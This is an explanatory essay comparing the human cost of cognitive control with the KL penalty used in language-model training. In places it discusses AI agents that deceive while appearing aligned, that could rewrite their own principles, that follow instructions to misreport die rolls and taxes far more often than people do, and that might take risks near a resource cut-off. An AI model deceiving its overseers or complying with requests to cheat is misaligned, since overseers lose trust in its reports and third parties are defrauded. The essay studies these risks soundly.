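# How the cost of human cognitive control differs from a tunable KL coefficient in AI agents

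## One formula for human habit and AI training

Cognitive control means directing thought and action toward a goal instead of following a more automatic response, and people find it costly. In one influential neuroscience model, this cost is a penalty for departing from a default way of acting. Developers train many AI agents with a penalty of the same mathematical form, but they choose its strength and can set it to zero. Which of the protections that people get from being anchored to their defaults do AI agents lack?

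### The penalty and the behaviour it produces

A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action open to an agent in a given situation. The default policy is the one the agent would follow if it made no effort to do otherwise. If someone walking home turns left at a certain crossing 99 times in 100 without thinking about it, their default policy there is 0.99 for left and 0.01 for right. For a language model, which produces text one fragment at a time, an action is a fragment or a whole reply. Engineers call the default the reference policy, and it is usually the model before the training in question.

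KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a policy π departs from the default π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln[ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

The sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Each term carries the weight π(a), how often the agent takes that action under the new policy, so making a rare action common is expensive, while swapping one common action for another is cheap. The agent then maximises

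J(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β, the KL coefficient, converts divergence into units of reward. Neuroscience papers often write it λ. The product β · KL is the control cost: what the agent gives up, in reward, by acting differently from its default.

A little algebra yields the best policy for a single decision. Moving the reward r(a) inside the logarithm turns the objective into

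J(π) = −β · Σ π(a) · ln[ π(a) / ( π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) ) ]

The denominator is nearly a policy itself, except that its values need not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, and let π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z. Then

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The agent cannot change β · ln Z, and the remaining divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026) concludes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that maximising reward under this penalty is the same task as imitating a particular target distribution, the default tilted toward reward.

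Suppose that for the walker at the crossing, turning right today is worth 5 more units of reward than turning left. The default odds of turning right are 1 to 99. At β = 1, the formula multiplies these odds by exp(5), about 148, which raises them to roughly 3 to 2. Other values of β give very different odds.

| β | Probability of turning right | KL divergence | Control cost | Expected gain in reward |
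|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.09 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 2.28 | 4.98 |

When β falls from 2 to 0.5, the non-habitual action goes from unusual to almost certain. The control cost is very small at β = 2 because the walker mostly stays with his habit. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 hardly changes the total cost, although he moves much further from the default. A small observed cost can therefore mean either a strong pull toward the default or an easy choice.

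Only the ratio of reward to β enters the exponent. Multiplying every reward by ten gives exp(10r/β), which is exp(r/(β/10)), so the agent behaves as if β had been divided by ten. With an advantage of 0.5 instead of 5, the walker at β = 1 turns right 1.6% of the time. That rises to 60% if either the advantage grows tenfold or β drops to 0.1. How closely an agent keeps to its default behavior therefore depends on anchor strength, the KL coefficient β relative to the scale of the rewards. An experimenter who sees only the walker's choices cannot tell larger rewards from a smaller β.

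An action with default probability zero stays at zero, because the exponential factor multiplies zero, and any policy that used the action would have an infinite divergence. Taking any other action with certainty carries a finite penalty of β · ln(1/π₀(a)), which is 4.6β for an action with a default probability of one in a hundred and 13.8β for one in a million. The penalty grows slowly, increasing by only 6.9β when an action is a thousand times rarer. Dymetman notes that standard language models give every possible output at least some probability, so the formula does not completely rule out any of their outputs.

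Letting β shrink toward zero also differs from removing the penalty. Dymetman shows this for rewards that are either one or zero, as when a program checks whether an answer is correct. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy drops all wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the proportions they had under the default. In his toy case, the default gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct, so their probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. At β = 0, the objective no longer depends on the default, and a policy that always repeats a single correct answer scores as well as one that preserves those proportions. Dymetman adds that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, and he argues that pushing β toward zero then tends to concentrate the trained policy on a few correct answers anyway.

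### Piray and Daw's model of human planning

The formula came to neuroscience from control engineering, where Todorov and others studied systems that incur a penalty only when they are steered away from their default motion. A rocket, for example, burns fuel to do anything other than fall under gravity. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) used this mathematics to model decision-making in the brain.

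Most decisions lead to further decisions. In a maze, the value of a left turn depends on the turns that follow. Piray and Daw therefore replace the reward in the one-step solution with the value of the state the action leads to, meaning all later reward minus all later control cost. The default policy supplies provisional assumptions about those later choices, which reduces the computation enough for a brain to plan. This is their reason for the control cost. The calculation centers on a matrix called the default representation, which records how close each state is to every other for an agent that follows the default policy. Because the matrix does not depend on where the rewards are, the agent can keep it when its goals change and find new values by simple linear arithmetic.

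In Piray and Daw's simulations, the default biases choices but does not determine them. On a decision tree seven levels deep, with a random cost at every node, a model whose default was to choose evenly among the branches found paths with total costs close to the lowest possible. The model also reproduced the result of a classic experiment in which rats explored a maze with two end-boxes and then received a shock in one of them. On the next trial, the rats avoided the path to that box, though they had not walked it since the shock. The method assumes that an agent can reliably control each step, and Piray and Daw construct a task in which it goes wrong. The model heads for a state where chance alone decides between a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, because it values that state as though it could choose the gain.

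Habits form gradually when the default changes with experience. After each step, Piray and Daw raise the default probability of the move just made by a small fraction (0.01) of its distance from one, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely moves and always makes the same one. The default probability of the neglected move falls from 50% to about 33% after 100 repetitions and about 8% after 1,000. It takes some 9,800 repetitions to reach the 1% of the walker at the crossing. Because this probability never reaches zero, the agent can always override the habit at some control cost.

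Whether the habit helps depends on how the task changes. Piray and Daw trained the model for 1,000 episodes to find a goal in one room of a four-room building. When they moved the goal elsewhere in the same room, the trained default did better than a uniform one. When they moved it to a different room, the trained default did worse, because the model tended to enter the old room first. In a simpler choice task, the bias toward the old response grew with β. When all rewards are zero, the model's best policy is the default policy. It therefore behaves like rats that have learned to associate a light with a certain food. When they see the light, they favour the lever that delivers that food, even if they are full.

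The test closest to everyday self-control is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as RED in green ink, and must name the ink colour. Reading is the more practised response, so people are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. Piray and Daw give naming the ink colour, the response that requires control, a default probability of 0.2 and set the reward to 2 and β to 1. With no reward for an error, the one-step formula then gives a correct answer about 65% of the time. A response with a default probability of 0.8 is correct 97% of the time for the same reward. Doubling the reward raises the two figures to 93% and 99.5%, so the gap shrinks from 32 points to 6.

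People show that pattern in milder form. Piray and Daw compare their simulation with results from *The influence of reward associations on conflict processing in the Stroop task* (Krebs, Boehler and Woldorff, 2010), in which people named ink colours better when those colours were tied to money. A follow-up with fourteen volunteers, *Reward Associations Reduce Behavioral Interference by Changing the Temporal Dynamics of Conflict Processing* (Krebs, Boehler and colleagues, 2013), reports the size of the effect. Two of the four ink colours earned ten cents for a fast correct response and lost ten cents for a slow or wrong one. With the unpaid colours, people erred on about 16% of trials where word and ink clashed and on 9.6% where they matched. With the paid colours, they erred on between 8% and 10% of clashing trials and 6.9% of matching ones. Responses were also faster with the paid colours,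 averaging 489 milliseconds compared with 570 for the unpaid ones.

These results support the broad claim that people trade control against reward, but they are weaker evidence for the KL formula in particular. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* fits the earlier Krebs data with a different cost function, so matching the Stroop result does not single out Piray and Daw's. That model also adds an intrinsic reward for getting the answer right. The KL account seems to need something similar, because with no reward its formula would return the default, and people on unpaid trials name the colour correctly far more often than one time in five. Incentives also do not shrink the interference in every design. *The influence of reward in the Simon task* compared two groups under different reward arrangements and found Stroop effects of 32 and 27 milliseconds, which did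 not differ significantly. The same manipulation did reduce interference in the Simon task, a related test of conflicting responses, from 49 to 20 milliseconds.

### How the penalty entered language-model training

Engineers who train generative models took the formula from the same branch of control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) began with a neural network trained on data to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. They rewarded it for following rules of music theory, but knew that these rules capture only part of what makes a melody good. To keep the rest, they penalised the new network's KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original, which they called the prior policy. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and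 subtracts the divergence. Multiplying the divergence by c instead would favour the same behaviour, so c plays the role of β. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the original network's, and the method also improved a model that generates drug-like molecules.

OpenAI researchers applied the idea to training on human preferences in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. They showed people four candidate texts at a time, asked which was best, and trained a second network (the reward model) to predict those choices. They then trained the language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly, but subtracted from each score β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for the text to the original model's.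 On average, that subtraction is the KL penalty, and the paper gives the same exponential solution for the ideal policy.

They give several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model, which was trained on the original model's texts, still gives sensible scores. In some tasks labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Models trained without it produced strings of cheerful words, such as repetitions of "easily", with no sentence around them. The penalty protects fluency more dependably than content, as an accident in the same project showed. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still pulled the model toward natural language. Because labellers had rated sexually explicit text very low, the model learned overnight to write nothing else, in coherent English.

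Ziegler and colleagues also had to decide how strongly to hold the model to its original behaviour. They first rescaled the reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one over the original model's outputs, so that β would mean the same thing from run to run. They then fixed β at 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for another. At 0.1, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of one summary over another by exp(10), about 22,000, if it scores one standard deviation higher. In other experiments they set a target divergence of 6 or 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), and a control rule adjusted β by at most 2% at a time to keep the model near that target. The formula describes the ideal end point in all these cases. On a task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate that ideal, their trained model fell well short of it after two million sample texts, and longer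 training closed most of the gap.

Both uses of the formula can be read as Bayesian inference. Piray and Daw note that the default policy can be treated as a prior belief about how to act, and reward as the evidence that updates it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that training a language model with a KL penalty is also an approximate form of Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior. It adds that the penalty is popular but its motivation "is not widely understood". Dymetman describes the dominant algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check, as optimising the same KL-penalised objective, though some developers now drop the penalty.

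The shared equation applies at different times in the two cases. In Piray and Daw's model, the agent incurs a control cost each time it plans, and the default can keep learning from what the agent does. Jaques, Ziegler and their colleagues put the penalty in the training reward and use a frozen copy of the original model as the default. After training, the language model generates text from its learned policy, with no further penalty for departing from the original.

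### Candidates for protection

Piray and Daw wrote about planning, while the engineers wrote about getting useful text from imperfect rewards. The idea that human control costs are a safeguard AI agents might lack is an inference from comparing the two literatures. Piray and Daw come closest to it when they suggest that a default can hold behaviour to policies that have worked reliably in the past, so that departures are presumed to be costly. Three features of human anchoring could offer this kind of protection.

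One consequence is that the formula penalizes every departure from the default. On this account, a person who has never falsified a record would need a larger gain to do it than someone who does it routinely, and small temptations would usually not be enough. The formula makes an unusual act less likely but not impossible, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. The same kind of penalty applies to giving up a bad habit. Piray and Daw connect learned defaults with craving and relapse in drug abuse.

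The content of the default matters as much as the penalty for leaving it. People form their defaults over years of acting and living with the results. If ordinary life has made honesty and caution routine, the pull toward routine favors honesty and caution. A base model, trained only to predict text, gets its default from the long history of other people's writing. Whether that default gives comparable protection is a separate question from the size of β.

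The remaining candidate is a limit on sustained effort. People seem unable to override their habits indefinitely, which could restrain a long and elaborate scheme more than a single lapse. The KL objective has no term for fatigue, so at a given β the thousandth departure is penalized exactly as much as the first. If people's capacity for effort does run down with use, Piray and Daw's equation omits this, and an AI agent could match the equation perfectly without having the limit.

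## The case that an adjustable price removes the protection

Acting against habit takes effort that people cannot choose to eliminate. Because this is true whatever their motives, it slows any plan that needs long stretches of unaccustomed behaviour, including plans to deceive or exploit others. A developer training an AI agent, however, can lower β, the weight on the KL penalty, or omit the penalty altogether, which lets reward move the agent further from its old behaviour. On this view, the formula applies to AI agents as well as people, but it does not guarantee agents the same restraint, because it does not specify how large β is or who chooses it.

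Defenders of this view have to show that the effort of acting out of character holds people back, separately from conscience and fear of punishment. If people refrain from elaborate wrongdoing mainly out of decency or fear, a machine without this control cost lacks little protection.

### Burnout as a brake

The most explicit statement of this view is an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The essay describes burnout as a safety feature that evolution produced by accident. The danger it addresses is an AI that behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal, without any inner conflict. The author asks why people so rarely become stable, capable deceivers of this kind.

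The essay's answer starts with basic drives, such as the needs for rest, connection and meaning, which it attributes to old biological systems that the planning part of the mind cannot change. Someone whose deception conflicts with these drives can only suppress them, and according to the essay, suppression wears down the body through stress hormones and constant vigilance. Eventually the person becomes exhausted, anxious or depressed and can no longer pursue long-term plans or keep up the deception.

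The essay argues that because a software agent's principles and planner are both code, an agent that detects a conflict between them could edit its principles at once and feel no strain. In its example, a human with a chance to advance a career by betraying a friend might lose weeks of sleep, while an AI would update an estimate and carry on. The essay proposes keeping the agent's principles in a protected, read-only layer of the computer system that can halt the planner. The argument covers only systems that can change their own objectives, so the essay excludes GPT-4, for instance, whose weights stay fixed after training.

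Psychopaths look like a counterexample, since they seem to deceive others without much distress. The author predicts that they either need less effort to suppress bodily signals or keep their strategies simple, and says that most are impulsive and unstable and few are masterminds. On this account, the effort of suppression still limits their deception, but at a higher threshold. This reply makes the theory hard to refute because it can explain either outcome: a person who deceives others for decades must find suppression easy, and one who breaks down has reached the limit. Testing the theory would require a separate measurement of how much effort suppression takes each person.

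One of the essay's proposed tests would use such a measurement to check the prediction that people who spend less energy suppressing bodily signals keep up false fronts for longer and score higher on psychopathy scales. The author also expects more stable deception in species with more flexible drives. An AI agent with lasting memory, given a reward that conflicts with its intended goal, should settle into one of two distinct patterns, one of them a coherent and possibly deceptive strategy. Organisations set up so that abandoning their founding values would harm them should keep to those values better than organisations that rely on formal rules alone.

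The essay expresses high confidence in the core mechanism but reports no results from these tests and no data showing that exhaustion ends dishonest careers sooner than honest ones. That comparison is crucial because a nurse on a long run of night shifts overrides the need for rest at least as much as a fraudster does. If exhaustion stops both of them, it limits effort in general and gives no special protection against harm.

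### Arguments from tirelessness

Most writers who note that machines do not tire treat this as an advantage in capability. The blogger Dmytro Nikolaiev calls the absence of fatigue one of the biggest practical advantages of machines over people, because patience rather than intelligence often limits real work. He adds that AI has no cost of switching between tasks, a cost that psychologists use to study cognitive control in people. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How smart could a superintelligence get?* describes minds that never sleep or eat as physically possible. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of ten advantages that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected digital intelligences to have. These claims support the case about restraint only if tiredness limits harm as well as achievement.

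*The peril of laziness lost* (2026) argues that good programmers are lazy because their time is short, so they look for simple designs that will spare them work later. Work costs a language model nothing, so the model has no such reason to simplify and will go on adding code. The essay cites the technology investor Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with AI. By comparison, all of DTrace, a tool for inspecting running software, has about 60,000 lines. An engineer who examined Tan's website found several sets of testing code, a stray text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. This example is an anecdote about quality, and it concerns the cost of any work, whereas a KL penalty applies only to departures from a default. It does show how removing an unwelcome limit can also remove its benefits.

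Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, made a more general version of this argument in a comment under Stuart_Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014). Evolution adapts creatures to constraints, and the adaptations often use energy. Polar bears, for example, spend energy growing thick fur. If the Arctic became warm, bears without the fur would do better and the fur would disappear. Sotala suggests that much of human nature may consist of similar adaptations. Conscious thought, for example, may exist to handle situations that learned habits cannot, and might become unnecessary in a creature that had the right habits from the start. If technology removes the constraints, it may also remove what people value in the adaptations. Extending this to restraint is an inference. It would mean that people are cautious partly because departing from routine has always taken effort, and that agents that can depart from routine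 without effort would have no reason to develop the caution. Sotala presented his argument as a sketch that needed evidence and a co-author trained in biology.

### People and machines told to cheat

The closest experimental evidence concerns a moral cost rather than an effort cost. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) propose that people asked to act dishonestly are reluctant to see themselves as dishonest, and that machines lack this reluctance. They had 390 people write instructions for human and AI agents who would report die rolls for them, with higher reports earning more money. Another 975 people played the human agents and had a financial incentive to comply. In a second task, the agents declared income, and 35% of that declared income went to the Red Cross as a tax.

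Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. AI agents carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced all four with newer models, so the percentages are weak evidence about present systems.

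Something restrained the people but not these models. The study does not show that it was a penalty for departing from a default, because the experimenters did not vary β or measure the moral cost separately from the refusals it is meant to explain. Adding a few words to the prompt also changed the models' behavior without retraining. The experimenters tried three warnings, each placed either in the background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the request. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six combinations of warning and placement. Compliance therefore depends heavily on the instructions given to a finished model, which the argument about β leaves out.

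### Who sets the price

Developers choose β for each training run, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and can set it to zero, whereas no person can do the same to their own control costs. This contrast is an inference from comparing the two uses of the formula, and the claim about people does not follow from the mathematics. Piray and Daw note that in their model the bias toward the default vanishes in an appropriate limit. Experiments on people would have to show how close a real brain can come to that limit.

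Other people can sometimes lower a cost that a person cannot lower alone. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine do it, for the same few cents per roll. Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who had to write the machine's rules and about 50% among people who chose its training data. When people only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, about 15% asked for honest reports. A repeat with 801 people gave very similar figures. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions reduce the moral cost of cheating because people can request it without spelling it out. If so, a software designer can adjust a human cost too, though not by setting a number as with a KL coefficient.

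Some writers worry that an advanced agent could change its own settings. *Position Paper* (2025), on what people can expect from autonomous agents with general intelligence, warns that "factory settings" for good behaviour could disappear through gradual dilution or deliberate choice. Losing them would be more serious than a low β, but it requires an agent that keeps learning or can modify itself. In ordinary training, the agent has no more control over β than a person has over the effort of breaking a habit, and the developer can raise the coefficient as well as lower it.

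The best technical reply is that some training algorithms normalise rewards, which prevents larger rewards from reducing the KL penalty's relative weight as a smaller β would. These algorithms replace each reward r with (r − m)/s, where m is the average reward and s is the standard deviation. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies m and s by ten, so the normalised rewards do not change, and neither larger stakes nor a careless choice of units can reduce the penalty's relative weight.

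Normalisation still leaves β to the developer, and it can magnify small temptations. Suppose the walker whose default is to turn right once in a hundred times faces only this crossing in training. If an engineer normalises over the default policy's choices, the standard deviation is about a tenth of the reward gap between left and right, however large the gap. Turning right therefore has a normalised advantage of about 10. At β = 1, the formula gives a 99.6% chance of turning right whether the reward gap was 5 or 0.5. Without normalisation, the chances are 60% and 1.6%. A fixed human cost of control would filter out the smaller temptation, but this procedure treats both temptations the same.

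### When the agent pays

Piray and Daw's agent incurs the control cost at every step, whereas a language model incurs it only during training. The trained network performs the same operations to produce a piece of text whether that text is common or rare under the reference policy, so an unusual act takes no extra computation. The claim that this timing matters for safety is again an inference.

The timing of the penalty makes no difference to behaviour as long as circumstances stay as they were in training. At β = 1 and an advantage of 5, a walker who faces the penalty at the crossing turns right 60% of the time, and so does a machine whose training reached the ideal policy for the same rewards. If the advantage falls to 0.5, the walker's rate drops to 1.6%, and if it rises to 10, the rate climbs to 99.6%. A machine with fixed weights and no information about the change stays at 60% in both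 cases. Applying the penalty only in training thus protects the machine from bribes it cannot detect, but it also means the machine keeps departing from its default when there is little to gain. A language model may learn about the stakes from a user's description and respond to them. In situations unlike any in training, the penalty never compared its behaviour with the default, and what it does depends on how its training generalises.

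People can also reach a point where departing from their original default takes almost no effort, because practice changes the default. Under Piray and Daw's learning rule, each repetition makes an action a little more probable by default. If someone with a 1% default probability of falsifying a record does it at every opportunity, that probability rises each time and falsifying takes less effort.

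| Falsifications so far | Default probability of falsifying | Control cost of the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.6β |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3β |
| 100 | 50% | 0.7β |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.1β |

The first hundred falsifications take about 136β of effort in total, compared with 460β if the default had never moved. By the end, this person resembles a finished model, with most of the effort already spent. For humans, then, the effort is mainly an obstacle to starting. But the person makes the early, hardest attempts at work, where colleagues may notice, and may need months to find a hundred opportunities. A developer can take a network through a comparable change during training, before anyone outside the company has used it.

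### Whether the cost builds up

The burnout essay predicts that a false front becomes harder to maintain over time, whereas under the learning rule it becomes easier. Both could be true over different periods, since people may tire during a day but form habits over months. Finding out how much people's capacity for effort declines requires measuring fatigue, but the consequences of such a limit are easy to calculate.

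Suppose each act out of character gains a person 10β in reward and initially carries a penalty of 4.6β, which tiredness raises by 1% with each act. The person stops after just under 80 acts, because the penalty for the next one would exceed the reward. The KL penalty does not grow with repetition, so an act that is worth doing once stays worth doing however often it is repeated. This contrast, too, is an inference from the form of the equation.

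The penalty adds up within a single piece of text. A long plan may earn one reward at the end, while every unusual step adds to the penalty. A hundred steps, each with a default probability of one in a hundred, add about 460β, which the final reward must outweigh. That is a real obstacle to elaborate schemes in training, but it may be smaller than it looks because a language model's default depends on the text so far, and a base model continues the patterns it finds there. After ten lines of a forged report, an eleventh forged line may be quite probable under the default and add very little to the penalty.

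Developers and users can impose a different constraint when the model runs. They can cap the money an agent may spend or the number of tokens (fragments of text) it may process. Such a cap ends a long scheme as surely as exhaustion would stop a person. It also ends long honest tasks, and it does little against harm that takes only a few tokens, such as a command to delete a database. The operator can immediately start a new run with a fresh allowance, whereas an exhausted person has to sleep first.

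A budget can also change how an agent behaves before the agent exhausts it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that enter a state they cannot leave when they run out of resources. It draws on earlier work showing that such states strongly reshape behaviour, and it warns of conflicts of interest when an agent and the person it serves face different limits. A budget is therefore an uncertain substitute for fatigue, because an agent close to a final cut-off might take risks to avoid it, whereas a tired person usually does less.

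### How much one agent can do

A person can give close attention to only one demanding task at a time, so a scheme that needs constant control competes with the rest of that person's life. Software has no corresponding limit on how many demanding tasks it can run at once. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast and exact copying as one of the most basic features of software, and argues that population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime. Sotala's analysis of the advantages of digital minds adds that they can move to more powerful hardware, while people cannot drastically upgrade their brains. Neither work is about control costs. The connection is an inference from how training works, since the KL penalty applies once, while the weights are changing, and its size does not depend on how many copies later run.

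People can work in parallel by recruiting others, but each recruit has their own habits and may refuse. Suppose a fraud needs ten accomplices, and each independently agrees 40% of the time, the upper end of the human range that Köbis and colleagues found. The chance that all ten agree is about one in 10,000. At the 95% rate of the AI agents in the die-roll task, it is about 60%. Real conspirators improve their odds by choosing accomplices carefully. Copies of one model share the same weights, so if one complies with a request, the others probably will too, and the chance for ten copies may be well above 60%. Köbis and colleagues also argue that even if people ask machines to cheat no more often than they ask other people, dishonesty will increase if delegation becomes easier and more frequent.

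Hardware and money limit the total amount of work that AI copies can do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* acknowledges that copying is easy only when computers are available, and every running copy uses electricity and processor time that someone must buy. These expenses may be decisive for a poorly funded group, but they do not rise when the work departs from the default. A company that has bought enough computing power for a thousand copies to keep honest accounts could have the same copies falsify them at about the same expense, whereas a thousand human bookkeepers would each have to overcome the habits of their trade.

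## The case that the contrast is overstated

The claim that AI agents lack a human protection seems to depend on people's control costs being fixed by biology. Several neuroscientists argue that the brain computes these costs and would have good reason to impose them even if thinking used no energy. If they are right, the KL coefficient β is a setting in people as well as in AI training, and the two cases differ only in how easily the setting can be changed and who can change it. These theories are about brains, so applying them to machines is an inference.

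### Why a brain would keep β above zero

Piray and Daw state that their model penalises unusual actions for computational reasons, not because they use up energy. The penalty allows a shortcut in planning but also biases the agent toward the default. The lower β is, the closer the agent's plans are to optimal, so Piray and Daw ask why the brain does not always keep β near zero.

Part of their answer is that neurons have limited precision. The shortcut multiplies very large numbers, which represent rewards, by very small ones, which represent how hard it is to reach those rewards under the default policy. Suppose a goal worth 10 units is ten steps away on a path with no branches, and each step subtracts 1 unit. The agent has to multiply exp(10/β) by exp(−10/β). At β = 1, these numbers are about 22,000 and 0.00005. At β = 0.1, they are about 3 × 10⁴³ and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A neuron has a maximum firing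 rate and cannot signal arbitrarily fine differences, so a brain that plans this way must keep β large enough for its neurons to represent both numbers.

Computers can represent a far wider range of numbers. At β = 0.01 the larger number has 435 digits, too many for the standard 64-bit format, but a programmer can avoid the problem by adding logarithms instead of multiplying. The usual methods of training language models never compute these products. If limited precision were the only reason for control costs, machines could avoid those costs and the contrast with people would hold.

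The rest of Piray and Daw's answer follows from treating the default as a prior belief, whose influence on a decision should depend on how reliable it has been. This applies to any agent that has to estimate the value of untried actions. Suppose an agent's default is to follow its habit 90% of the time and spread the other 10% evenly over a hundred untried actions. Each of these actions is really worth 1 unit less than the habit, but the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest of the hundred estimates will typically be about 1.5 units above the habit's value. At β = 1, the agent still follows its habit about 94% of the time. At β = 0.1, it almost always abandons the habit, losing a unit each time.

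Better evidence would correct this mistake, but faster hardware would not if the agent used it to consider more untried actions, because more of them would look better than they are. If the errors shrank to a tenth of their size, the agent could use β = 0.1 and still almost always keep to its habit. A well-designed machine would therefore need some penalty for the same reason a person does, and could safely lower it as its knowledge improved. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar reason for their KL penalty, since their reward model gave sensible scores only for texts like those it was trained on.

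However, the argument only covers mistakes about reward. A person or machine with good evidence that a fraud will pay has little uncertainty left to justify caution. If the brain lowered β whenever a person was sure of a gain, that person would lose the protection of a higher β when wrongdoing is most tempting.

### What else the mind could be doing

In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort measures the opportunity cost of a task, which is what a person gives up by continuing it (recounted in Holton and Holton, 2026, *When do we experience effort?*). Attention and working memory can serve only one demanding task at a time, so using them for one means forgoing the rewards of another.

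*Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) extends the idea to any choice between a quick default and a more careful response. Someone paid to keep a hand in icy water during an experiment, for instance, has to keep suppressing the urge to pull it out, and cannot use the same attention for anything else. Working out the value of every alternative use would take effort, so Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on a rough substitute, the average reward it has been earning per unit of time. Suppose careful thought takes ten seconds longer than habit and brings in 5 more units of reward. Thinking is the better choice for someone who has been earning 0.2 units a second and would give up 2 units in that time, but not for someone who has been earning 1 unit a second and would give up 10.

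The benefit of thinking depends on how much a person's choices affect the outcome. Boureau and colleagues measure this by the gap between the best available result and an average one. When the gap is small, even someone with plenty of time might as well act on habit. They warn that their rule is crude because it treats attention as either fully occupied or free and ignores effort whose benefits come only later, such as training a weak employee.

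On this account, the cost of overriding a habit varies with a person's circumstances. Boureau and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided mental work less when they were paid for it. That result is weak evidence that the cost varies, since someone with a constant β would also work harder for a larger reward. They also cite evidence that people exert different amounts of control depending on whether an experimenter has led them to believe that self-control runs out. This is stronger evidence, because only the belief changed, not the reward.

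If control is costly for people because attention is scarce, more hardware could remove most of that cost for an AI agent. An operator with spare processors can run a second copy of the agent on another task. The opportunity cost then falls to the price of processor time, which also varies with circumstances but is no higher for unusual work. Of the computational theories, this one least supports the view that people and machines are in the same position.

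### Interference and the trouble with switching

The idea that attention is scarce doesn't explain why it should be scarce in an organ as large as the brain. In a talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen asked why a brain with "thirty billion cores" cannot do two sums at once. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, attribute the limit to tasks sharing representations, the patterns of neural activity that stand for things such as words or colours. A person who reads one sentence aloud while writing down another from dictation needs the same representations of words for both tasks, and the two get mixed up. On this view, cognitive control imposes the one-at-a-time limit to prevent such interference.

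A brain could avoid the interference by giving each task its own representations, but it would then have to learn every task from scratch. Musslick, Öczimder and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, propose that multitasking is limited because the brain trades it off against the more efficient learning that shared representations allow. Someone who has learned to read words can use that knowledge in hundreds of later tasks. In simulations of simple networks, even modest sharing sharply reduces the number of tasks a network can perform at once, and making it larger hardly helps.

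This complicates the idea that hardware removes the cost of control. A bigger artificial network that shares representations between tasks could run into the same interference. Separate copies of the network would avoid it because each has its own activity. They would also keep most of what sharing contributed to learning, because they all start from the same trained weights. A brain cannot get both benefits because it has to learn and act with the same tissue.

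Musslick and Cohen relate a further limit, on how intensely people can concentrate on a single task, to a trade-off between stability and flexibility. Committing strongly to a task protects against distraction but makes the task harder to drop when something more important comes up. An experiment by Rogers and Monsell (1995) provides evidence that mental settings take time to change. People who alternated between judging letters and judging digits were slower just after each switch, but less so if they had longer to prepare. Ritz, Leng and Shenhav reanalysed the data in *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (2021) and found that the delay shrank exponentially with preparation time.

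Exponential decay gives a rough idea of how much strong commitment slows switching. If half of the old setting disappears every quarter of a second, someone who commits twice as strongly needs an extra quarter of a second to return to the same level. A brain that often has to switch would therefore benefit from penalizing intense concentration.

An AI agent faces the same dilemma. It should ignore irrelevant text it comes across during a task, but stop promptly when its user corrects it. More hardware would not settle how firmly a single agent should stick to its task. A KL penalty would not settle it either, because it pulls the agent toward its default policy whether or not that policy is to accept corrections. If human control costs come from this trade-off, a machine needs something that serves the same function, but β may not be it.

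### Too many ways to reach the same goal

Ritz and colleagues begin their explanation with movement. A person can reach for a cup along countless paths, and can follow each path by bending the shoulder, elbow and wrist in countless combinations. Early in the twentieth century, researchers at the Central Labor Institute in Moscow first formalised the problem of how the body chooses among these options. One solution is to add a small penalty for muscular force, which makes the least effortful movement that reaches the cup the best one. Mathematicians call adding such a penalty regularisation.

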